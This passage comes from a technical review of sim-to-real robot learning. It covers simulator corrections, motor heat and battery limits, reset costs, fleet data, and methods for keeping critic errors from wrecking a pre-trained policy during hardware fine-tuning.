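4. The new policy controls the real robot without the correction.

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction weakens the simulated commands. The policy then has to learn to jump with the robot's actual strength.

In the replay test between simulators, the correction cut the error after one second from 81 mm to 38 mm, whereas fitting constants cut it only to 78 mm. On the real G1, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a motion the correction had not been trained on. The hardware comparison covers only these two motions.

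Collecting data to correct the simulator also strains the hardware. When Gao and colleagues did this, the motors overheated and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motions, so they settled for 100 and corrected only the ankles, whose linkage is hard to model.

Later work refines the same idea. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) describes a separate correction for each group of similar motions. *QuadVerse* (2026) first matches the simulated terrain to the real ground, so that the network does not treat the effect of a bump as a motor error. It then uses about ten minutes of walking data and caps the size of the correction. *Contact-UAN* (2026) applies a learned correction to the commands of humanoids and keeps the simulator's own contact calculations.

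Dao and Fern removed the need for motion capture by comparing recorded and simulated values without regard to their order in time. For each joint, they sort the recorded angles and the simulated angles and add up the differences between entries of the same rank. If the real joint passes through 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulated one through 20, 30 and 10, the total is zero. They do the same for joint speeds and the policy's commands, where a timing fault that changes the gait usually shows up.

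They tested this on a Go2 with a spring tied to one hind leg. The original policy drifted by more than 2 m in some four-second walks and could not walk sideways in one direction. A little over four minutes of recordings were enough to train a correction to the motor torque. After further training in the corrected simulator, the robot could walk in every direction and stayed within about 0.5 m of its intended path. When the Go2 walked on its hind legs without the spring, its largest drift fell from 1.2 m to about 0.25 m.

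Engineers need some idea of how the simulator is wrong before they choose a correction, because a more flexible one is not always better. In one sim-to-sim test, a second simulator stood in for the robot. When the two simulators differed only in joint friction and inertia, fitting six constants recovered almost all of the lost performance, while neural-network corrections brought no improvement. When the second simulator had a spring on one joint, the networks helped, and fitting constants made the policy perform much worse than it did with no correction.

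*World Translation* (2026) raises the more general objection that learned corrections usually depend on the assumption that the robot's recent history reveals whatever the sensors cannot measure. Dao and Fern's networks receive three successive readings of joint angle and speed. These readings can show that a joint is lagging, but they can hardly show that its motor has been warming up for half an hour.

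These corrections also depend on the robot running long enough before it fails to produce useful data. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, fell backward whenever Dao and Fern commanded it to walk backward, so their recordings contained no successful backward steps. The corrected simulator did not reproduce the fall, and the retrained policy failed in the same way. Adding the falls to the data does not solve the problem, because the search can match them by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason. The policy then learns to compensate for a fault that the real robot does not have. The method therefore offers little help with the dangerous states that a fallback has to handle.

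### Whether the robot still needs to practise

Much of the research on walking robots supports zero-shot transfer. Bjelonic and colleagues used their fitting method on three main robots and more than ten others. A 4 kg robot trained this way climbed 20 standard stairs in 46 seconds.

Cameras and contact make transfer harder but not impossible. The G1 that Xue and colleagues trained entirely in simulation opened real doors in 83% of trials. Expert operators who controlled the same robot through a virtual-reality headset succeeded in 80%, and beginners in 60%. The simulated doors varied in appearance, hinges, latches and handle resistance. The policy first learned to imitate a teacher that had privileged information. It then trained further in simulation with a reward for success, and learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never demonstrated.

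The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds because steering a humanoid through a headset is awkward. A person opening the door by hand would almost never fail, while the policy failed about once in six attempts. Xue and colleagues also had to build a wide range of simulated doors and start from an existing walking controller. For a narrower task, practice on the robot may take less work. As and colleagues' arm grasped the cube almost every time after roughly ten minutes of fine-tuning, including resets.

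That arm's failure before fine-tuning does not prove that such tasks require hardware training. Wider variation in simulated contact might have been enough, but As and colleagues did not test this. The argument for hardware practice is stronger when engineers do not know which physical detail the simulator gets wrong, or when the robot changes after they have fitted the simulator. A policy with memory can adjust to some changes, but Dao and Fern point out that it is robust only within the range of physics it was trained on. If a joint wears beyond that range, engineers have to record new data and correct the simulator again, or let the policy learn on the robot.

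## Battery, heat, wear and supervision as limits on hardware training

A robot that moves for 20 minutes at 50 control steps a second records 60,000 transitions. A simulator running 8,192 robots in parallel produces that many in eight steps, which is 0.16 seconds of simulated motion. The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* runs at 20 control steps a second, so it records only 24,000 transitions in 20 minutes.

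Collecting 20 minutes of movement data also takes much longer than 20 minutes. The table shows a hypothetical two-hour session in which a four-legged robot practises for 20 seconds at a time and needs 10 seconds to return to its starting position.

| What happens | Minutes left | Transitions left |
|---|---|---|
| The team has the robot for two hours | 120 | 360,000 |
| The motors cool during two 20-minute breaks | 80 | 240,000 |
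| Someone changes the battery (5 minutes) | 75 | 225,000 |
| Someone tightens a loose leg joint (15 minutes) | 60 | 180,000 |
| Resets take a third of the remaining time | 40 | 120,000 |

The robot practises for a third of the session, and the simulator would match the result in 15 steps.

### Heat and battery charge

The heat a motor produces grows with the square of its torque, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. The robot shuts down when any one motor overheats.

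In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) drove the Unitree Go2-W, which has wheels in place of feet, at 1 m/s in air of about 28 °C, using the manufacturer's controller. After 34 minutes the hottest motor reached 84 °C and the robot stopped. On two earlier outings it had stopped after 36 and 26 minutes.

The wheels cannot steer, and Matsuzawa and colleagues noticed that the legs slowly spread apart as the robot drove straight ahead, so the hip motors needed more and more torque to hold the weight. They trained a policy in simulation that lifts the feet in a half-second cycle, which lets each leg return to its place under the body. With this policy, in the same conditions, the robot's hottest motor levelled off near 60 °C, and the robot drove for 51 minutes without overheating. The new policy's squared torque, summed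 over the joint types, was about 15% higher than the manufacturer's but 60% lower in the hips, so the robot avoided overheating by spreading the work across its joints rather than by reducing the total.

They left temperature out of the training, partly because a motor hardly warms up within one simulated episode. Ségas and colleagues found a way around this for the ordinary Go2. Ségas and colleagues first built a thermal model with 13 parts, one for each motor and one for the body. The temperature T of each motor follows

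C · dT/dt = P − g_air (T − T_air) − Σₖ gₖ (T − Tₖ)

Here C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and P is the heat produced by torque, friction and electronics. The other terms are the heat flowing to the air and to neighbouring parts. In the model, moving air makes the front-leg motors lose heat to the air 50% faster at 1 m/s than at a standstill.

The researchers fitted the model to two recordings of one Go2 robot, each more than four hours long. They measured electrical power as well as temperature, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and heat flow in the model would give the same temperatures. On 21 other runs, some with a second Go2, the model's typical error was below 1 °C.

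Setting dT/dt to zero for all 13 parts gives 13 linear equations, and their solution is the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept its current gait. This prediction changes within one gait cycle, even though the real temperature hardly moves. During training in Isaac Lab, the program computed it from about a second of torques and joint speeds and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

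penalty = 0.2 × [ (1/12) Σⱼ xⱼ²⁰ ]^(1/20), where xⱼ = max(0, (Tⱼ − 40) / 40)

Tⱼ is the predicted final temperature of motor j in °C. The power of 20 makes the result depend mostly on the hottest motor. Suppose one gait heats one motor to 80 °C and leaves the other eleven at 40 °C, while another heats all twelve to 60 °C. The bracketed expression, with its root, is 0.88 for the first gait and 0.50 for the second, so training favours the second. A plain average of the xⱼ would be 0.08 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so it would favour the first gait, which overheats a motor.

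The policy learns which ways of walking score badly, without taking temperature as an input. It ends up walking on straighter legs, which need less torque at the calf joints.

| Test on the real Go2 | Policy | Time | Distance | Why the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Baseline | 19 min | 1.1 km | Overheating |
| Flat floor, 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Heat-aware | 174 min | 10.0 km | Empty battery |
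| Factory circuit with stairs, no load | Baseline | 111 min | 6.2 km | Overheating |
| Factory circuit with stairs, no load | Heat-aware | 193 min | 11.2 km | Empty battery |

With the load, the robot drew 142 W under the heat-aware policy and 244 W under the baseline. Under the heat-aware policy, the hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature, although the room was warmer than in the baseline's test (26 °C against 22 °C).

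The baseline was easy to beat, however. In simulation, with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C, its hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C, compared with 72 °C for the heat-aware policy and 80 °C for a baseline with an extra penalty on squared torque. The shutdown temperature was about 86 °C, so this much simpler penalty might also have prevented the 19-minute shutdown, though with a smaller margin. Each time in the table comes from a single run. The heat-aware policy followed speed commands on simulated stairs slightly less accurately than the baseline, by 0.02 to 0.03 m/s.

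This is one of the clearer cases of protective behaviour that carried over from simulation to hardware. With the heat-aware gait, the real robot was heading for a temperature 0.8 °C higher than in simulation when unloaded and 4.6 °C higher when carrying a load, and the margin was wide enough to absorb the difference. The result depends on a thermal model fitted to real recordings and on steady walking. A policy without a temperature input cannot respond to a hot motor by slowing down. Motors can become hot in an accident, as when the wheels of a Go2-W became entangled with another robot's on an outdoor course and its motors heated up sharply until it came free.

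Other researchers do account for how hot the motors are. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a policy that kept a robot with a 3 kg load below its temperature limit, but made it walk cautiously even when the motors were cool. Ségas and colleagues report that the policy extended walking time from 7 minutes to 27. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) proposes a second policy that adjusts the first one's commands as the motors warm up, so that the robot can move freely while they are cool.

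The heat-aware gait raises the number of transitions a robot can collect in one outing from about 57,000 to 522,000. It also avoids long breaks for cooling. Based on the fitted values for a thigh or calf motor, and ignoring neighbouring motors, a motor at rest loses about 40% of its excess heat in 20 minutes, so one that stopped at 86 °C in a 22 °C room would still be at about 60 °C. Fine-tuning could undo the advantage because a changed gait loads the joints differently. Engineers could in principle keep the heat penalty in the reward on the robot, since it needs only torques and joint speeds, which the Go2 reports. Ségas and colleagues trained only in simulation and did not try this.

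A battery can also fail long before it is empty, because its voltage drops when the motors draw a large current. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) describes an upward jump that drew enough current to cut the robot's power. The researchers added the voltage drop to the simulator, matched it to logs of real jumps and penalized it in the reward. After that, no hardware trial lost power. Losing power is especially serious during training, because a fallback policy running on the same battery cannot catch the robot.

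### Falls and repairs

*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-legged robot that weighs 16 kg without arms and is as tall as a five-year-old child. It fell 38 times during testing and debugging: 15 times on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone brick and 3 on a running track. The only two hardware failures were caused by loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was walking again within 3 to 5 seconds.

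At a rate of two failures in 38 falls, a robot would need about two repairs over 40 falls, the number Ha and colleagues' constrained Minitaur needed to learn walking in simulation, and about five over 100 falls. Few other humanoids are likely to do as well, because Liao and colleagues designed theirs to survive falls, with strong aluminium parts and most cables routed through the joints, where movement wears them less. Robots can also fail from hard use, as two G1 humanoids did while Gao and colleagues were collecting data.

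Robot arms also wear out, though less dramatically. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged the running time, total joint rotation and number of calls for human help for every attempt by a small home-built arm. Joint rotation is only a proxy for wear because it counts a smooth movement and a jolt of the same length equally, and a learning policy makes many jolts.

### Who resets the robot

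One person could pick up and operate the Berkeley Humanoid indoors. According to Liao and colleagues, a full-size humanoid needs two or three people and a crane, and its motors are strong enough to injure someone nearby. On the Go2-W's outdoor course, an operator walked with the robot and once pressed the emergency stop because of an oncoming vehicle.

That button sets the commanded speed to zero, so the robot still relies on its learned controller to stop. This is reasonable for a policy that engineers have already tested, but during fine-tuning, the policy may have just changed for the worse. Cutting the motor power does not depend on the policy, but it makes a legged robot collapse.

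A simulator can easily put the robot back in a starting position. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train simulated robots from a wide range of positions around an object. On hardware, researchers try to make the robot do the resetting. One approach trains a second policy to undo what the first has done. Another uses tasks that reset each other, and Telrandhe and Sharma report that an earlier team trained a robot hand this way for more than 60 hours without human resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, moves the objects back using ready-made skills. For humanoids, *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) mentions a system in which a second robot resets and supports the learner.

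Telrandhe and Sharma's arm had two tasks, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out, and each undid the other. But the arm sometimes knocked the cube out of reach, and a person had to step in. Under the simpler of two rules for choosing the next attempt, it succeeded in 79% of attempts and spent 27% of its running time on failures. Its policies did not change during the test, but a reinforcement learning algorithm could have learned something from the failures.

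The researchers propose to choose each attempt by its expected gain minus its cost:

value = G − (λ_t · t + λ_d · d + λ_h · h)

G is the gain in skill, or success when the policy is fixed. The variables t, d and h are seconds, joint travel and calls for help, and the λ values are the weights the operator gives them. Suppose a success is worth 1, each second subtracts 0.01, and joint travel and calls for help subtract nothing. A 30-second attempt with an 80% chance of success is then worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A 48-second attempt with a 20% chance is worth 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28, so the arm should move the cube or ask for help instead. So far they have tried such a rule only on recorded logs.

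Some resets don't need a person. One of the arm's policies succeeded when run on its own but failed all five attempts in continuous practice, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Returning the arm to its usual starting pose fixed this. *CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Resetting the scene less often made learning less efficient, but returning just the arm to its starting position raised one policy's success rate by 25 percentage points, or by 10 points when the scene was reset an eighth as often.

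Many robots can also share the practice. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots contributed attempts to train one shared policy, and its success rate at packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The policy learned by imitating successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot if all 96 were running. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working, but people still had to judge every attempt and reset the scenes.

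*Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses reinforcement learning across a fleet of robots, and operators take over when an attempt needs correcting. *SOP* (2026), another fleet system, also depends on human corrections or on rewards designed for each task. A fleet collects more data than a single robot, but far less than a simulator. At 50 steps a second, 96 robots would record 5.76 million transitions in 20 minutes, while 8,192 simulated robots would produce as many in 14 seconds of simulated motion.

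### How much real data simulation can replace

Two studies from 2026 measure how much simulated practice helps when real data is scarce. Both use imitation learning, in which a network copies demonstrations, rather than reinforcement learning on the robot.

Kamat, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation*, used two robot arms with many-fingered hands. Five people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered simulated copies of the arms and recorded 75 hours of demonstrations in a week. The researchers trained a policy on these demonstrations, then on one to two hours of real ones for each task, and compared it with a policy trained only on the real demonstrations. Each policy had 20 trials per task and was scored on the average share of the task the robot completed.

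| Task | With simulated pre-training | Real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Racking plates | 80.6% | 66.9% |
| Hanging mugs | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Playing Jenga | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Stacking cups | 55.6% | 35.0% |
| Tossing bottles into a bin | 68.8% | 47.5% |

The average gain was 18 percentage points, but it depended heavily on the policy's design. This version could use a short history of what it had sensed and done, and it planned only a few actions at a time. In the other three versions that Kamat and colleagues tried, pre-training added 3 points or less. Both policies in the table had the same amount of real data, so the comparison shows how much pre-training improved performance, but not how many real-world hours the simulation saved.

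In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) taught a cheap arm to move a chess king between two named squares. They started from a large model already trained on other robots and trained one version on 10,000 simulated demonstrations before the real ones. They ran each policy 25 times on the real arm, and a person reset the king every time.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with simulated pre-training | Successes without |
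|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 128 | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 256 | 14 to 17 of 25 | 5 to 10 of 25 |

The ranges in the last row come from different lengths of training. With simulated practice, 32 real demonstrations worked about as well as 256 without it, which suggests an eightfold reduction in the demonstrations needed. However, the whole real dataset contains only about half an hour of motion, and Kripner and Straka call these results partial. With one training run per setting and 25 trials each, the size of the reduction is very uncertain, though a difference of 18 successes to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

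The saving may not carry over to reinforcement learning on hardware. A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes while it discovers the good actions that a demonstration would have given it for each state. Kripner and Straka also tried a form of reinforcement learning in the simulator, training a small network to correct the policy's commands, but it brought no improvement in any of four runs.

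Learning a simulator from real data can also save robot time. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) recorded about 30 minutes of a legged robot's movement per task under 20 policies, adapted a learned model of the robot's motion to the recordings, and trained the original policy further inside that model. The original policy had failed every trial, both with a 15 kg load and on an oily plastic sheet. After the further training, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oily sheet.

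### How scarce data affects safety

Safety interventions take up limited robot time that could be used for learning. If a fallback policy takes over ten times a minute for two seconds each time, the learning policy loses a third of its practice. Engineers may be tempted to let the robot lean further before the fallback steps in, which yields more data but leaves less time to prevent a fall. They can also compensate for scarce data by reusing every transition many times, but the policy then changes faster than new observations can correct it.

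Rare failures may not appear in the data. If a policy falls at random about once every 100 minutes, roughly four out of five 20-minute runs contain no fall. A cost critic trained only on such a run has no example of a fall to learn from. Over the same 20 minutes, 8,192 simulated robots with the same failure rate would fall about 1,600 times. Training therefore has to rely mostly on simulation for examples of rare dangers, although simulated contact forces are least reliable in a fall.

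The robot's motors weaken as they heat up and the battery drains, so the replay buffer can hold different results for the same command in the same posture. If the policy receives neither temperature nor voltage, the critic can only learn an average of these results, which may be wrong for a cold robot with a full battery. A policy fine-tuned late in the session could learn to command harder pushes to make up for weak motors, and then push too hard after a battery change. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

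Drift also distorts comparisons. If engineers test the original policy in the morning and the fine-tuned one in the afternoon, the motors may be warmer and the battery charge different for the second test. The Go2-W's motors started its six long runs at temperatures from 30 to 46 °C. Telrandhe and Sharma plan to run 20 sessions of each test condition, alternating the conditions in random order so that heat, lighting and wear affect all of them about equally. That design takes more than three hours of robot time per condition, which leaves less time for training.

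## Why fine-tuning can destroy a simulated skill, and how to prevent it

A robot that performs passably with its simulated policy can get worse once it starts learning on hardware. As and colleagues had this problem with all three of their machines, an arm, a quadruped and a race car. When they fine-tuned with ordinary SAC settings, training was unstable and none of the machines improved. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish two degrees of damage. *Unlearning* is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning. The robot may recover, but the drop uses up some of its limited practice time. *Forgetting* is a loss so severe that further training hardly ever brings the skill back, so the pre-training is wasted.

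### The downward spiral

The trouble starts in the critic. Write Q_φ(s, a) for its estimate of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s, where φ stands for the critic's weights, and write θ for the actor's weights. Training lowers two losses, both averaged over transitions from the replay buffer:

L_critic(φ) = E[ ½ ( Q_φ(s, a) − y )² ], where y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

L_actor(θ) = −E[ Q_φ(s, a) ], where the actor π_θ chooses a

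Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and Q̄ is the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. (SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour to both losses.) The measured reward r appears only in the critic's loss, where the rest of the target y is the critic's own estimate of future reward. Because the actor is trained on the critic's estimates instead of measured reward, it learns to choose actions with high estimates, even where those estimates are wrong.

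On a real robot, this can produce what As and colleagues and others call the "downward spiral":

1. The same command now has a different result, so the critic's estimates are wrong even in familiar states.
2. Some actions have estimates that are too high, and the actor shifts towards them.
3. The changed policy takes the robot into states that it rarely visited in the simulator.
4. The critic's estimates there are even less reliable, and they enter the targets for earlier steps.
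5. The actor follows the new errors, and the cycle repeats.

Real data corrects the critic, but slowly. Suppose the critic values every step of a stumble at 60 because the robot always recovered in the simulator. On hardware, the robot pushes off hard, slips, and falls at the end of the third step. It earns a reward of 1 for each step and nothing after the fall. The table shows the critic's estimates if each round of training moves them all the way to their targets, with γ = 0.99.

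| | Hard push | Step after it | Last step before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simulation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After round 1 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 60.8 | 1.99 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 2.97 | 1.99 | 1 |

The correction moves back only one step per round, and the estimate for the push that caused the fall rises at first. If the actor is updated during the first two rounds, it learns to push hard more often. Real training is slower, because each update moves the estimate only part of the way to its target and the target network lags behind the critic. With a common setting, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, so it takes about 140 updates to close half of any difference between them.

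As and colleagues observed the spiral directly in a simulated race car whose dynamics they had changed slightly after pre-training. They compared the critic's estimates with the rewards the car later collected. Under ordinary SAC, overestimates spread through the new data as the driving got worse. With the settings described below, most errors stayed close to zero.

The critic can also undervalue actions. Zhou and colleagues pre-trained policies on fixed datasets, in some tests with algorithms that deliberately give low values to actions missing from the data. When fine-tuning began, those low values entered the targets for new transitions, and the critic came to undervalue the policy's own good actions. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of a policy trained with one such algorithm, CQL, fell almost to zero and never recovered. The same happened with IQL, which they class instead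 as a method that constrains the policy's behaviour. The critic fitted the new data well throughout, but its errors grew on the old data, which it no longer trained on. A small loss on recent transitions therefore does not show that the pre-trained knowledge is intact.

### How far a wrong critic can push the actor

As and colleagues also explain the spiral mathematically. For any fixed policy and fixed mix of data, training would settle at some critic weights φ_eq. The *tracking error* e = φ − φ_eq is the difference between the current weights and φ_eq. The value of φ_eq shifts whenever the actor changes or new data enters the buffer, and it shifts a lot at the switch to hardware, when the buffer first receives transitions with real physics.

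The actor is updated once after every M critic updates. The analysis compares the actor's new weights with the weights it would have reached if the critic had already settled:

‖θ_new − θ_settled‖ ≤ β_π · ‖C‖ · q^M · ‖e‖

- β_π is the actor's learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- ‖C‖ measures how sensitive the actor's update is to errors in the critic's weights.
- q is the largest share of the tracking error that can remain after one critic update. The analysis assumes that it is below 1.
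- M is the number of critic updates before each actor update.
- ‖e‖ is the size of the tracking error before those M updates.

With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves up to 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave at most 12%. Raising M from 1 to 20 therefore shrinks the bound about 7.4-fold. Cutting the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 shrinks it another 30-fold, for a total reduction of roughly 220-fold if the other terms stay the same.

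The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| q | Reduction from raising M to 20 | Reduction with the lower learning rate as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.4-fold | 222-fold |
| 0.99 | 1.2-fold | 36-fold |
| 0.999 | 1.02-fold | 31-fold |

When the critic learns slowly, because its learning rate is low or the buffer holds few relevant transitions, a delay of 20 updates does little to protect the skill, and most of the protection comes from the actor's lower learning rate. However, that lower rate shrinks the useful part of each actor update along with the harmful part. A longer delay removes only the harmful part, but it also means fewer actor updates.

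The bound covers a single actor update and assumes the networks are roughly linear near the resting point. It limits how far that update can differ from the one a settled critic would produce, but even a settled critic can be wrong about actions the robot has never tried. The bound gives a reason to expect the settings to help, but experiments are needed to confirm it.

### The recipe and its tests

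As and colleagues did more than 100 training runs on the physical Franka arm, Unitree Go1 and race car. They ran each experiment three times, changing only the random seed, and measured the total reward per episode. Episodes lasted up to 250 steps on the arm and the car and up to 1,000 on the Go1. They trained between episodes, with 1,250 critic updates each time, so the policy never changed while the robot was moving.

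**Retained replay.** The program keeps old transitions in one buffer and new ones in another, and draws each training batch from both:

batch = (1 − α) × old data + α × new data

The share of real transitions in the training data, α, starts at 0.5 and rises to 1. Including simulated transitions at first keeps the values the critic converges to from jumping when the first real transitions arrive. α then rises to 1 because the simulator's physics doesn't match the real robot's.

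In the main hardware test, the old data came from the robot's earlier trials, not from a simulator. Each experiment had four trials. The robot learned from new data alone in the first trial, and in each later one it started over with the recordings of all previous trials. Performance improved on all three robots as the recordings accumulated. Some of that gain must come from having more real data, so this test does not isolate the old data's effect on stability.

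A separate comparison, apparently also on hardware, used the buffer from simulated pre-training and raised α from 0.5 to 1 over five episodes. Keeping the simulated data made learning faster and more stable, even without real data collected beforehand. On the arm and the car, As and colleagues also tried starting α at 0.1 and 0.9. Both worked, but starting with more new data improved performance and made training less stable.

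A team that no longer has its old data can use a **warm start**, running the pre-trained policy unchanged for a while to fill the buffer before updating the networks. Zhou and colleagues showed the value of this with a Franka arm that inserted a pegged block into a frame. Their policy, pre-trained on about 17,000 real transitions, succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm start and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A competing method, which had the same data in its buffer but started with untrained networks, still failed every time after 50 minutes. The pre-training data came from the real arm, so the policy did not have to adapt to different physics. Smith and colleagues also used a warm start when they fine-tuned their A1 in 2021, after pre-training its policy in simulation.

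For the warm start, As and colleagues collected 5,000 transitions on the arm and the Go1, and 1,250 on the car, which is 21 seconds of driving at 60 steps a second. Without these transitions, performance on the Go1 and the car dropped noticeably at the start of fine-tuning, while the arm learned well either way. The three robots differ in too many ways to say why, so a warm start is best seen as a precaution that takes little data.

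**Delayed actor updates.** The actor is updated once for every 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. On hardware, As and colleagues compared this with updating both networks equally often and at the same learning rate, giving both versions the same warm start. The slower actor improved on all three robots. The usual settings failed on all three despite the warm start, which makes this comparison the study's strongest result.

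The hardware test changed the delay and the learning rate together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Both changes also make the policy change more slowly. The actor gets about 62 updates per episode instead of 1,250. If the optimizer is Adam, which moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, a weight can shift by at most about 0.0006 per episode. With 1,250 updates and a learning rate of 0.0003, the limit would be about 0.38, or roughly 600 times as much. The slower actor may therefore help partly because it stays close to a policy that already works fairly well, whether or not the critic catches up.

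In simulation, As and colleagues tested a range of delays by training each policy in one simulator and fine-tuning it in another with different physics. In the second simulator, a soft ball replaced the arm's cube, the car had realistic tyre friction, and the ground was more slippery for the Go1 and a G1 humanoid. Training became more stable as they raised the delay M from 1 to 5, 10 and then 20, and lowered the actor's learning rate. TD3, which normally updates its actor after every second critic update, behaved similarly, so the problem is not limited to SAC.

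**Restored optimizer state.** As and colleagues also carry over the optimizer's running averages and the target network, but they don't report a comparison with and without this step.

With the whole recipe, the arm reached its almost perfect success rate after roughly ten minutes, and the Go1 became more robust to unfamiliar commands. The car reached its parking spot faster and more precisely after 20 attempts. Those attempts took less than a minute and a half of driving in total, even if each ran its full length.

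### Using the simulator as a fixed guide

The recipe lets a simulation-trained critic adapt before the actor moves far. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead freeze what the simulator taught about which states are good and use real data to learn how to reach them. Pre-training provides a value function V_sim(s), which estimates the future reward from a state rather than from a state and an action. During fine-tuning it changes the reward for each step:

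r̄ = r + γ V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

Suppose a robot pushing a puck receives a reward of −1 and moves from a state valued at 40 to one valued at 45. With γ = 0.99, the changed reward is −1 + 44.55 − 40 = 3.55. If it moves instead to a state valued at 38, the changed reward is −3.38. The robot learns whether a push helped before the puck reaches its goal.

The policy then maximizes the changed reward over only H steps. Most of the value terms cancel in the sum, which leaves H real rewards plus the simulated value of the state the robot ends up in:

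r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀)

The smaller H is, the more the method relies on the simulator rather than on real experience. The SAC-based version uses H = 1, so its critic learns only from the changed reward, with none of its own estimates in the target. This removes the feedback that drives the spiral, but the errors in V_sim remain. If V_sim gave a slipping posture the same value as a stable one, real falls would not correct that value.

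Yin and colleagues state a condition under which a frozen value function is good enough: from every real state, at least one action must earn a changed reward of zero or more on average. They illustrate it with a motorized pendulum whose real joint has friction that the simulator lacks. The real motor needs more torque than the simulated one, but it can still bring the pendulum to the same next positions. The ordering of states therefore holds, even though the right actions differ. (The example assumes that the motor has torque to spare, which may not be true of a hot motor on a low battery.)

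Under this condition, their theorem gives a much tighter bound on the loss in performance than earlier theory. Suppose V_sim is wrong by at most ε in every state. Ignoring constants, the earlier bound is γ^H/(1 − γ^H) times ε, and the new one is γ^H times ε. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1, these are 99ε and 0.99ε. Neither bound includes errors in any learned model of the robot's motion.

The experiments used a Franka FR3 arm on five tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator modeled the towel and the ball as pucks. Policies transferred without further training did poorly on all five tasks, even when they had been trained with domain randomization or in simulators fitted to real data. With simulation-guided fine-tuning, the arm reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at insertion within two hours. Ordinary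 SAC and several other fine-tuning methods learned more slowly and reached lower success rates. A version of simulation-guided fine-tuning that changed the reward but kept the long horizon had the same problems, which suggests that the shorter horizon is essential.

Before fine-tuning, Yin and colleagues ran the policy trained in simulation 20 times on the real arm to fill the buffer. They then kept the actor but gave the critic new random weights. For each real state in a batch, a learned model of the arm's motion added five imagined transitions. They left out simulated data because it had not helped, but it did help As and colleagues during the first few episodes. These findings are compatible because a critic that starts from random weights has no estimates from simulation to keep stable.

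The method needs a measured reward at every step. Yin and colleagues computed it from object positions, which they obtained with depth cameras and printed markers. They describe tuning the system for the real robot as time-consuming.

### Keeping the old policy available

In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) first build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the particular workspace and its objects, and train a camera-guided policy in it. They then start fine-tuning with an untrained actor and critic. The simulated policy stays fixed and helps the new one learn in two ways.

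A quarter of every training batch comes from successful simulated attempts, a quarter from successful real ones, and half from the replay buffer. The set of real successes begins with 20 attempts by the simulated policy and grows as the robot learns.

At each step, the simulated policy also proposes an action alongside the new policy's, and the program usually picks the one with the higher estimate. In the set-up for moving a banana onto a scale, the odds of picking each action initially depend on 50 times the difference between the two estimates, so estimates of 0.60 and 0.55 give the first action a probability of about 92%. The critic's targets also use the proposal with the higher estimate in the next state, so a bad proposal from the untrained new policy does not lower the target.

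Wu and colleagues compared this method with RLPD, which draws half of each batch from demonstrations, and with IBRL, which also uses actions proposed by a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. RLPD and IBRL each used 20 human demonstrations. The table shows how long the new method took to reach 100% success and how well the other two did after the same time, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Minutes to 100% | IBRL | RLPD |
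|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a banana on a scale | 37.5 | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Inserting toast into a toaster | 41.8 | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Lifting a can with a many-fingered hand | 20.0 | 81.7% | 65.0% |

The comparison partly reflects a difference in data, because SimLauncher had hundreds of simulated successes to learn from. When Wu and colleagues ran RLPD with different demonstrations on the banana task, 20 simulated demonstrations worked slightly less well than 20 human ones, but 100 simulated ones worked better. A larger number of simulated demonstrations can evidently compensate for their lower accuracy.

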